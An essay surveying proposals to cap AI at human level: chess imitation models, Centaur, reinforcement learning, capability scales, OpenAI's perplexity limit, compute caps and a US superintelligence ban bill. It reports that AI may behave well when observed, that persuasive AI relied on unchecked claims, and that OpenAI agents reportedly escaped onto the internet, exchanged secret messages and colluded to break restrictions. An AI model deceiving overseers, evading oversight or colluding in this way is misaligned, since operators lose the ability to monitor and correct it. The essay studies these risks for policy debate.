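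Leahy and Alfour took inspiration for the third phase from Voyager, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing small programs for tasks such as mining coal, then reusing them in later programs. People can read each program, or skill, before it runs, watch it while it runs and examine it afterwards. Leahy and Alfour admired this, but noticed that Voyager's library of skills quickly degenerated. It began with sensible skills for crafting a chest and mining coal, and ended up with a second version of a skill for mining exactly five pieces of coal.

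Tidier skills would help, but they would not by themselves limit what the whole system can do. A library of 1,000 skills allows a billion possible sequences of three. Testers could check every skill and still not know what a long combination would achieve, just as someone who knows all the rules of chess can't say how strong a player will become. The language model that chooses and writes the skills also remains a black box.

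The fourth phase contains the most original idea, an "empty" language model that would learn the patterns of language and reasoning before any facts. Its developers would then teach it facts one at a time, check what it inferred from each and undo the lesson if they disliked the result. They could leave out all knowledge of dangerous chemistry, for example, and have good reason to believe the model lacked it. It is unclear how far patterns and facts can be separated, since people learn to reason by reasoning about things. Leahy and Alfour said that building such a model was too expensive for them, so they were studying smaller changes to existing models.

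In the same month, Conjecture published two tutorials showing how to make simple games with Tactics. Neither the 2023 proposal nor the roadmap describes a trial in which designers predicted a system's abilities and then checked the prediction, which is the evidence the idea most needs. The roadmap also assumes that humanity will choose not to build superintelligence in the meantime, so the design relies on the kind of ban it might have made unnecessary. Connor Leahy, who led Conjecture until 2026, is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence.

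### Chess programs that play like people

While Conjecture was looking for the steps of human thought, other researchers trained models to do what people do and measured the result. Chess suits this kind of experiment unusually well because websites store hundreds of millions of human games and every player has a rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to take about 95 percent of the points in their games.

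McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built a set of chess models called Maia to predict the move a person would make rather than the best move. They trained nine versions, one for each band of ratings from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games from the website Lichess. Maia's first choice matched the move a person had played about half the time, compared with roughly 40 percent at best for Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines. Each version was most accurate for players near the rating it was trained on, so it had captured something about how players of different strength make mistakes.

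Matching human moves half the time is a good score, because people in the same position often play different moves, but it leaves plenty of room for moves a human wouldn't play. Maia's makers also warned that the models play better than their labeled ratings, because each one plays the typical move of a player at that level and avoids the occasional disasters. A person rated 1100 might play well for twenty moves and then give away their queen, which Maia is less likely to do.

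A later program, Allie, came closer. Yiming Zhang and colleagues trained it to imitate which moves people play, how long they think and when they resign (*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, 2024). They added a limited look-ahead that grows in positions where a person would stop to think. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, a range from near-beginners to grandmasters, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of only 49 points. This is the best evidence that developers can build an AI to match a chosen human level.

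Building Maia required a single agreed scale of ability, an enormous record of people at every point on that scale, and a task with fixed rules. Medicine, persuasion and engineering have nothing comparable. The limit is also easy to remove. Maia runs on an open-source engine with look-ahead switched off, and an owner who wants a stronger player can turn it back on by changing one setting.

### When the copy beats the players

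In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could exceed the people it copied, which Maia's makers had not set out to do. They trained language-type models on the written moves of Lichess games, with no rules, board or information about which moves were good, and excluded every player above a set rating. They then estimated each model's strength by playing it against Stockfish at reduced settings. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached about 1500, but the one trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

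The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40 percent of weak players find the good move, and the rest divide evenly among six different blunders, at 10 percent each. A model that copies these frequencies exactly will also play the good move 40 percent of the time. But users can set a number called the temperature, T, that sharpens or flattens a model's choices:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

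where pᵢ is the share of players who chose move i and qᵢ is the chance that the model plays it. At T = 1 the model copies the players. At T = 0.5 it plays the good move about 73 percent of the time, at T = 0.25 about 98 percent, and close to zero it plays it always. The blunders cancel out because the players made different ones. Edwin Zhang and colleagues proved that under their assumptions a model at T = 1 can't beat its best teacher, because its expected score is just the average of its teachers' scores.

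If 60 percent of the players make the same blunder, lowering the temperature makes the model worse, because it will then blunder every time. The method therefore removes only the mistakes that players don't share. The researchers suggested that this is why the 1500 model failed to improve, as the games it learned from were less varied. They also found that most of the gain came from a few positions where one choice mattered a great deal.

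The experiment used weak players, and a rating of 1500 is ordinary for a club player, so the result isn't evidence that imitation leads to superhuman chess. The model may have learned nothing that the players didn't know on a good day. But a person who performed at their best every day would be well above their usual level, and so would an AI trained to imitate that person. Plans to keep AI at human level through imitation need to allow for this.

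A model can also exceed its sources by combining them. For example, if ten specialists each correctly answer 90 percent of questions in their own field and 20 percent in the other nine, each scores 27 percent on a test that covers all ten fields equally. A model that learns from all of them, including which one to imitate on each question, scores 90 percent using only the specialists' knowledge. Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that machines have this advantage in general, because software can merge many abilities into one system, while people can't transfer their knowledge to one another as easily. He thought such a system might already outperform any one person on average, though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

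*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this selection of the right expert from cancelling out errors, and adds a third case, in which the model combines pieces of knowledge that no single source had put together. The researchers studied all three using simulated experts who each knew part of an artificial web of facts. This let them control exactly what each source knew, which is impossible with text from the internet, but it also makes it hard to say how much each mechanism contributes to a real language model.

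Eliezer Yudkowsky has given a more basic reason to expect models that imitate people to exceed human abilities. Predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. A person can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by its factors, but a model predicting the factors from the product must solve a problem that most computers can't. Training therefore rewards abilities the writer never needed, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will acquire them, since it can do well on most text while failing at the hard cases.

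Language models overtook people early at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) asked people to guess the next piece of a text and compared them with language models. People did worse than even quite small models, both in how often their first guess was right and in perplexity, which is higher when a predictor gives the real text a lower probability. Those small models were nowhere near human level at useful work. A model can evidently predict text better than people do and still be much worse than them at nearly everything else, so a developer couldn't use its skill at prediction to set a limit on its other abilities.

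### Centaur and the limits of a match

The most ambitious attempt to model people in general is Centaur, presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025). Binz and colleagues wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including over 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 participants in tasks such as gambling, memory, learning and reasoning. They then adjusted Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each participant's next choice.

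Binz and colleagues scored Centaur by the probability it gave to the choices that new participants made. It averaged about 64 percent, against about 57 percent for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. (These are the paper's average log scores, about 0.44 and 0.56, converted to probabilities.) Centaur could still predict choices when the researchers changed a task's story, replacing spaceships with magic carpets, and when they changed its structure. They presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

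Several psychologists disagreed strongly. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. People can repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. Training on millions of human choices had not given it the limit on working memory that Trazzi and Yampolskiy would have built in. The Llama model it was built on already had a far longer memory than people do, and the training put little pressure on the model to lose it. Stored at two bytes per parameter, Centaur also takes up about 140 gigabytes, fourteen times the storage that Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought safe.

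Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, raised a problem with this measure. Binz and colleagues mostly tested Centaur by showing it everything a real participant had done so far and having it predict the next choice, so each prediction started from real human behaviour. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur complete tasks by itself, its behaviour diverged systematically from people's. An AI at work would also have to act without a real person's record to correct it.

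Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether the model was following the tasks at all by replacing the instructions in some of them with an order to choose option A. A person who understood the order would pick A every time, but Centaur often still chose what participants had chosen in the original experiment. It had apparently learned statistical cues to the right answer that had little to do with the instructions. Psychologists may still find its correct predictions useful, but the result shows that a high score can come from a process quite unlike human thought.

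Even a perfect score would reveal little about a model's motives. A record of drug purchases, for example, would not distinguish an undercover police officer from an addict. Participants in psychology experiments mostly choose between harmless options for small rewards, so a model could match all 10 million choices without anyone learning what it would do with a chance to seize power. Trazzi and Yampolskiy repeat Bostrom's warning that a friendly AI and a hostile one both have reason to behave well under observation. They suggest logging the AI's internal processes and keeping it from erasing the logs, but this would help only if somebody could understand the logs.

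### Training without a human example

Imitation at least keeps people in view, because the model learns from what they did. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, need not refer to people at all. The difference shows in what each method maximises:

- imitation: the average of log π(y|x) over answers y that people gave to question x
- reinforcement learning: the average of r(x, y) over answers y that the model itself produces

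Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to an answer, and r is the reward for that answer. If r counts won games or correct proofs, no term in the second line represents the limit of human ability.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program trained entirely on games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a similar network on the games of human experts. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day, so past a certain point resembling people and playing well were different goals.

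Language models followed in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned from ordinary text and trained it by reinforcement learning alone on problems with answers a computer could check, without showing it any worked human solutions. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. The resulting model, R1-Zero, also wrote reasoning that was hard to read and switched between languages partway through. DeepSeek trained a later version partly on readable examples to correct this, which shows that developers can make a model's reasoning more human-like again.

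Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds much to a model's abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when each model had many attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly made the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. The experiments covered particular models and training methods, and AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning is not, in principle, limited to abilities a model already has. Even without new abilities, greater reliability can make a model better than the people it learned from, as lowering the temperature did in the chess experiments.

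Developers commonly reward good results while penalising the model for departing too far from its earlier, more human-like answers. A strict enough penalty might seem to keep it at human level. Suppose, though, that a model imitates people perfectly, and its owner has it write n answers to each question and keeps the best. By the standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, known as KL divergence, this moves the model by at most

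ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 1,000 answers that comes to about 5.9. A page of ordinary text carries hundreds of times as much information, so the penalty for the change would be very small. Yet the owner now consistently gets an answer that only about one person in a thousand would have matched. A person might have written any one of these answers, but no person gives such good answers every time. Choosing the best answer requires no further training, only enough computing power and a way to recognise it, so a ban on reinforcement learning would not keep an imitator at the level of the people it imitates.

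## Where human level lies and how it is measured

A rule that AI must stop at human level needs a number for human level. Chess skill is easy to measure because one rating scale covers every player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800, an average player at 1500, a professional at 2200 and the highest rating a person had reached at 2882. A professional can expect to score about 98 percent of the points against an average player, as can the record holder against a professional. All of these players are at human level, but a program as strong as the record holder would easily beat nearly every chess player.

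### Which human

Some researchers have tried to build a similar scale for other kinds of work. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* combines scores from 30 mostly technical and scientific tests to place people and AI models on the same scale.

| Group | Score | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
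| Expert in the field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | GPT-5, at 2.81, fell short |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GPT-5 fell well short |

By this measure, a ceiling at the average person would have taken effect around when ChatGPT appeared. The top performer is as far above the expert as the expert is above the average person, and a ceiling at that level would not have affected any model in the analysis. GPT-5 was the strongest of those models. Companies have since released much better ones, so AI may now have passed the committee and perhaps the top performer.

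The scale is less reliable than it looks in the table. It uses crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to represent average people. The analysis also excludes eight tests, mainly of common sense, because average people do so well on them that including them would greatly overstate those people's technical ability. Excluding them is reasonable for tracking scientific ability, but a law about human level in general could hardly leave out common sense.

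*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which measures capability on four scales instead of one, had scores for only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and test. Ordinary people had mostly taken easy tests and experts hard ones, so the model's builders had to assume that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at every skill.

Nobody has placed an organisation on either scale. Several experts pooling their answers to test questions do much less than a car company, where thousands of people divide up the design of a car over several years. A ceiling at the level of an organisation would permit a system that could do all of that work alone, and few people would call such a system human.

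Human level also changes over time. AI Impacts points out that the record chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. If a rule let AI be as good as the best living person, the limit would rise whenever people learned something from the AI. Drafters could avoid this by fixing the limit at the best human level as of a particular date.

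### How long AI stays in the human range

Developers also need enough warning to stop at the chosen level. The amount of warning depends on how long AI takes to improve from weak to top human performance.

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner's level, in 1957, to a rating above that of every human, in 2006. If progress had been steady, at about 43 rating points a year, programs would have passed the average player in the early 1970s and reached professional level around 1990. The 1957 date is uncertain because it comes from a graph with no stated source. The 2006 date depends on what counts as surpassing humans, since Deep Blue had already won its match against the world champion in 1997.

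AI also progressed slowly through the human range in other games. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross it, from before 1987 until 2017. AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for draughts and about 20 years for the video game StarCraft, where AI had reached only a high professional level.

Programs crossed the human range much faster in recognising photographs. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), they went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years, from 2012 to 2015. But the untrained level was the median score of five people, 81 percent correct, and the trained level was the score of the better of two annotators, 94.9 percent correct. With so few people, the true range could easily be wider.

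In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander recounts Yudkowsky's argument that the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might then get from the average person to Einstein in a day. Grace's figures for chess and Go suggest instead that the human range is wide.

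Alexander considered several ways to reconcile them. People may differ enormously from one another. Or human brains may be so badly suited to chess that beginners play about as badly as anyone can, in which case chess is a poor guide to other work. Or a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so only its average falls in the human range. He thought this was partly true, but found it odd that the average landed there so often. A reader who knew both chess and Go well added that chess programs had mainly needed faster computers, which arrived gradually, while Go programs had needed new ideas, which came suddenly.

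Recent AI has passed human performance much faster than game-playing programs did. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, human test-takers averaged 60 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent in May 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent in February 2026. If scores had risen steadily between those dates, by about nine points a month, AI would have gone from ten points below the human average to ten points above it in just over two months.

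The puzzles are only one test, and one that companies knew the public was watching, but AI has progressed similarly on others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software tests and structured medical diagnosis among the tasks on which AI passed recorded expert scores between 2023 and 2026. AI repeatedly went from well below the experts to their level in one to two years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI now takes months to saturate tests that their makers expected to last for years. Both reports concern tasks with clear questions and checkable answers, and AI may well take longer to reach expert level on work that is harder to score.

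On the Rosetta scale, AI gained about two points in roughly two and a half years. At that rate, it would go from the level of one expert to that of a committee in about half a year. That is very little time to notice that AI is near the ceiling, confirm it and get every developer to stop.

Capability also jumps from one model to the next. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it. If each new model gains about 20 points on a test and the ceiling is 60, a developer whose current model scores 50 should not train the next one, because it would score about 70. The developer would have to stop at about 40, or lower if the size of the jumps were hard to predict.

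### Ahead of champions, behind office workers

AI is already more persuasive than the best people researchers have tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In most of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again.

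The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. By the main estimate, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the AI. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

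When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They tested only written conversations between strangers, and an experienced politician or salesperson might do better than a debater. Even so, a ceiling at the level of the best human persuader would already restrict AI in this setting.

The same researchers tried slowing the AI down, much as Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed. Without limits, it replied in under a second with nearly 300 words. When they restricted it to a debater's pace, about 50 words and a minute and a half per message, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. It had been winning by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation against 12 at human speed, and claims persuaded people about equally well whether they were true or false.

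This is good evidence that limiting an AI's speed can bring one ability down to a human level. But that level was that of coached champions, and the slowed AI was still about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person.

AI does much worse on long computer tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the AI must follow a guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, check bank records, notice a new email that changes the task and ask the user about an inconsistency. Two people worked through each task to check that it was possible.

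The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks, at about $72 per task. In a breakdown by length, the models shown finished none of the tasks that take people more than about two and three-quarter hours. They could use the programs well enough but forgot instructions, missed new messages and guessed when they should have asked. On an older test whose tasks take people about two minutes, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent. Newer models have probably improved on these results.

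Even on the same tasks, the score depends on how testers count. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8 percent with partial credit, which *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) averages over all 108 tasks. The stricter measure counts a task only if everything is right. It is usually closer to what an employer wants, since a half-finished expense claim doesn't get reimbursed.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9 percent of the OSWorld tasks when it could give one command at a time and 18.2 percent when it could give several. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a much larger gap on a newer set of ARC puzzles, where this OpenAI model scored 62.7 percent in a neutral set-up and 99.9 percent in OpenAI's own, on the same day. A test score therefore doesn't show the most a model can do. If a developer stopped at human level based on the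 neutral score, a customer with better software might still get the model past that level.

A single threshold for all these abilities would prohibit pocket calculators if it applied as soon as an AI exceeded people at anything. If it applied only when an AI matched people at everything, developers could keep improving an AI that out-argued world debating champions, as long as it still failed at one routine task, such as filing an expense claim.

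A ceiling on an AI's average score is no better, because it can take effect much too late for some abilities and too early for others. If an AI scores 120 in persuasion, 100 on science questions and 20 on long office tasks, where 100 is the level of an expert, its average is 80. If every score rises by ten points a year, the average reaches 100 in two years. By then the AI scores 140 in persuasion, the ability most useful for manipulating people, but only 40 on office tasks.

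Separate limits on each ability would fit the dangers better than a single overall limit. *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* describes a way to score AI on many kinds of ability, because no agreed general scale is both easy to interpret and hard for AI to outgrow. A regulator could use such scores to limit persuasion and hacking strictly while allowing more skill at paperwork. But training a better general model usually raises many abilities together, so a developer would have to weaken some of them afterwards, in a way customers couldn't undo. The limits would also cover only the abilities that somebody had thought to test.

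### Limits by perplexity

Pachocki's proposal tries to avoid this problem by measuring what he takes to be the common source of a model's abilities. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Developers then use further training and other techniques to draw out what it has learned. In his November 2026 post for OpenAI, Pachocki argued that new abilities appear mainly because pretraining has produced a better predictor. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

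The calculation is simple. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and, before each token, gives a probability p to every possible next one. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(the token that really came next)

and perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to that power. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the right ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In base 2, the negative logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, so the log-perplexity is 2 and the perplexity is 2² = 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a log-perplexity of 1.33 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

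OpenAI published its own values, measured on its internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. Pachocki doesn't give the base of the logarithm, so the last column below assumes the natural logarithm, which is usual in this field, and converts each value into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

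| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI reports | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 converses fluently | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 reasons usefully step by step | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | A model starts to solve open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | OpenAI expects more new abilities, of unknown kinds | 50 to 51% |

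If the assumption about the base is right, ten percentage points separate the first ChatGPT from a system that does original mathematics. So a regulator would need to measure perplexity very precisely.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. He would define "well enough" by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current monitoring of the reasoning that models write out. He gave no figure for the limit and no date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed.

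Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI, called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around. Another METR employee thought it was much better than training compute, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Perplexity can also remain useful through several generations of models, unlike a test that AI masters within months.

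Pachocki himself listed four problems with perplexity. Companies use different training data and test texts, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable. Near that minimum, a tiny fall in perplexity could mean a large gain in ability.

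Log-perplexities are hard to compare across models partly because they are averages per token, and models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a model's negative log-probabilities for a passage add up to 200. If its software divides the passage into 250 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.80. If it divides the passage into 200 tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.00, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. That difference is as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the models that brought new abilities in mathematics. Companies could remove it by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would still need to agree on a test text. A developer trying to stay under a limit measured on code could also train its model on less code and more of everything else.

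The problem of later training is the most damaging, because OpenAI's record illustrates it. Mowshowitz observes that this measure changed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, while AI went from below the skilled generalist on the Rosetta scale to above the expert. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. A 2023 agreement among developers to stay close to GPT-4's perplexity would have done little to stop this progress.

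The flat stretch may partly be a measurement error. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published numbers don't correct for this. If the new method produces fewer tokens, later models would look worse at prediction than they are. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI admits to having little test text.

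Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of GPT-6.2 to 17 November, five days before Pachocki's post. With pretraining improving this quickly, a limit on perplexity would have constrained developers somewhat in 2026. But whenever the limit constrained them, developers would have a strong reason to spend more on later training instead, and they know from 2023 to 2025 how well that works.

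Human-level perplexity is also not a useful threshold, because even small language models predict text better than people do. In the 2022 study by Shlegeris and colleagues, 60 people guessed the next token correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. A model with 125 million parameters beat all of them. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

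Measuring people's perplexity was harder, because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. The researchers instead showed people two candidate tokens, asked how likely each was to be correct, and estimated perplexity from the answers. People again did worse, this time than GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

These estimates may understate human ability. Participants could choose only 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring confusing, and the gap in correct guesses narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have scored higher partly because they store more general knowledge. But even after a generous correction, people would score far below today's models, so a cap set at the human level would ban programs that nobody fears.

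No one can place human-level work on the scale by working backwards from abilities either. Pachocki concedes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value. Yudkowsky wrote in response that nobody on Earth had predicted it. OpenAI can't say what a model at 0.70 will do, or whether it will be below human level at hacking or well above it.

Perplexity could work better as a limit on how far developers go beyond their present models. Mowshowitz thinks the change in perplexity within one company's models matters most at first, which avoids most of the trouble with comparisons. Each company could promise, for example, not to go more than 0.03 below its current best perplexity until it had passed an agreed safety test. This would limit only the pace of change from each company's current level, which for OpenAI in November 2026 was already past the best human persuaders.

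## Ceilings proposed in law and by AI companies

Because human level is hard to measure, most people who draft AI ceilings also cap the computation used in training or ban particular abilities. Some of these substitutes would forbid AI well below human level, and others would allow AI far above it.

### Caps on computation

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives examples of AI that would stay legal because it lacks high autonomy, generality or intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but weak and passive, and AlphaGo is highly capable but only at playing Go. Aguirre considers systems with two of the three properties riskier, but he would allow many of them with careful management, including general systems at human level but not above it.

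To turn this into a rule, he would cap computation at 10²⁷ operations to train a system and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the first cap would allow roughly fifty times as much. The developer of a system with all three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm the system did, even if nobody had been careless.

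Computation is a poor measure of what worries Aguirre. A model trained well under the cap becomes much more autonomous when its owner gives it a computer and lets it act without approval. Aguirre wants companies to build composite systems, in which many limited parts together achieve high generality and ability while people stay closely involved in the system's operation. But the people would probably be the slowest and most expensive part of such a system, and an owner who removed them would have a system that combined high autonomy, generality and ability.

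Aguirre would therefore require a guarantee for any autonomous system, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already supply such figures for other dangerous machines. The strongest guarantee would be a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. Nobody can yet prove such a property of a large language model, but programmers can prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much longer ones.

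He also limited his claim about Tool AI, writing in March 2025 that people could probably manage it as long as it stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of that time. Companies have since gone well beyond those systems, so a government that adopted his plan now would have to make some models less capable or make a new argument that people can manage them.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The statement sets no numerical limit, names no agency to enforce the prohibition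 and specifies no penalty, which is presumably why people with such different views could sign it.

The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults at about the same time. About 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The result is consistent with the general distrust of AI companies, but the institute campaigns for a ban, and respondents give up nothing by asking for proof of safety. The majority might have been smaller if the question had mentioned slower medical progress or a Chinese lead.

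MIRI's draft international agreement of November 2025 is stricter and much more specific than Aguirre's plan. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. An international body would track AI chips and monitor smaller training runs, and the limits would last until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. The draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise developers could build more capable models every year under the same cap. If a country went ahead with a dangerous project, the others could, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by force.

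Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's because he wants to allow general AI at about human level. MIRI wants a wide safety margin because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, and it accepts that this margin would rule out much harmless AI.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar announced their plan on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

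Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence during those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released with the announcement, counted as superintelligence any AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This would have banned human-level AI. It might also have banned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

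In the sponsors' press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the definition covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. It also covers AI capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. The first part no longer covers AI that only matches human performance, and it does not specify which people the AI must exceed or how to count the domains. AI has already passed the average person on most technical tests but still fails at many long office tasks, so the choice of domains could determine whether an existing model is legal.

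However, the bill would probably still ban human-level AI, because it also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. An AI that only equalled human experts across most intellectual tasks would have several of these characteristics, because human experts can deceive people, break into computers and do AI research.

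Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they would ban. The sponsors' evidence supports this objection. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and how OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

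The sponsors could answer that this is why they want a ban, and that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from systems that have them. That answer is reasonable for hacking but weaker for deception, because any chatbot that can write a detective story can write a convincing lie. If the capacity to deceive is enough for a system to be banned, the prohibition covers nearly every language model. A rule against systems that deceive their operators in tests would be narrower and easier to apply.

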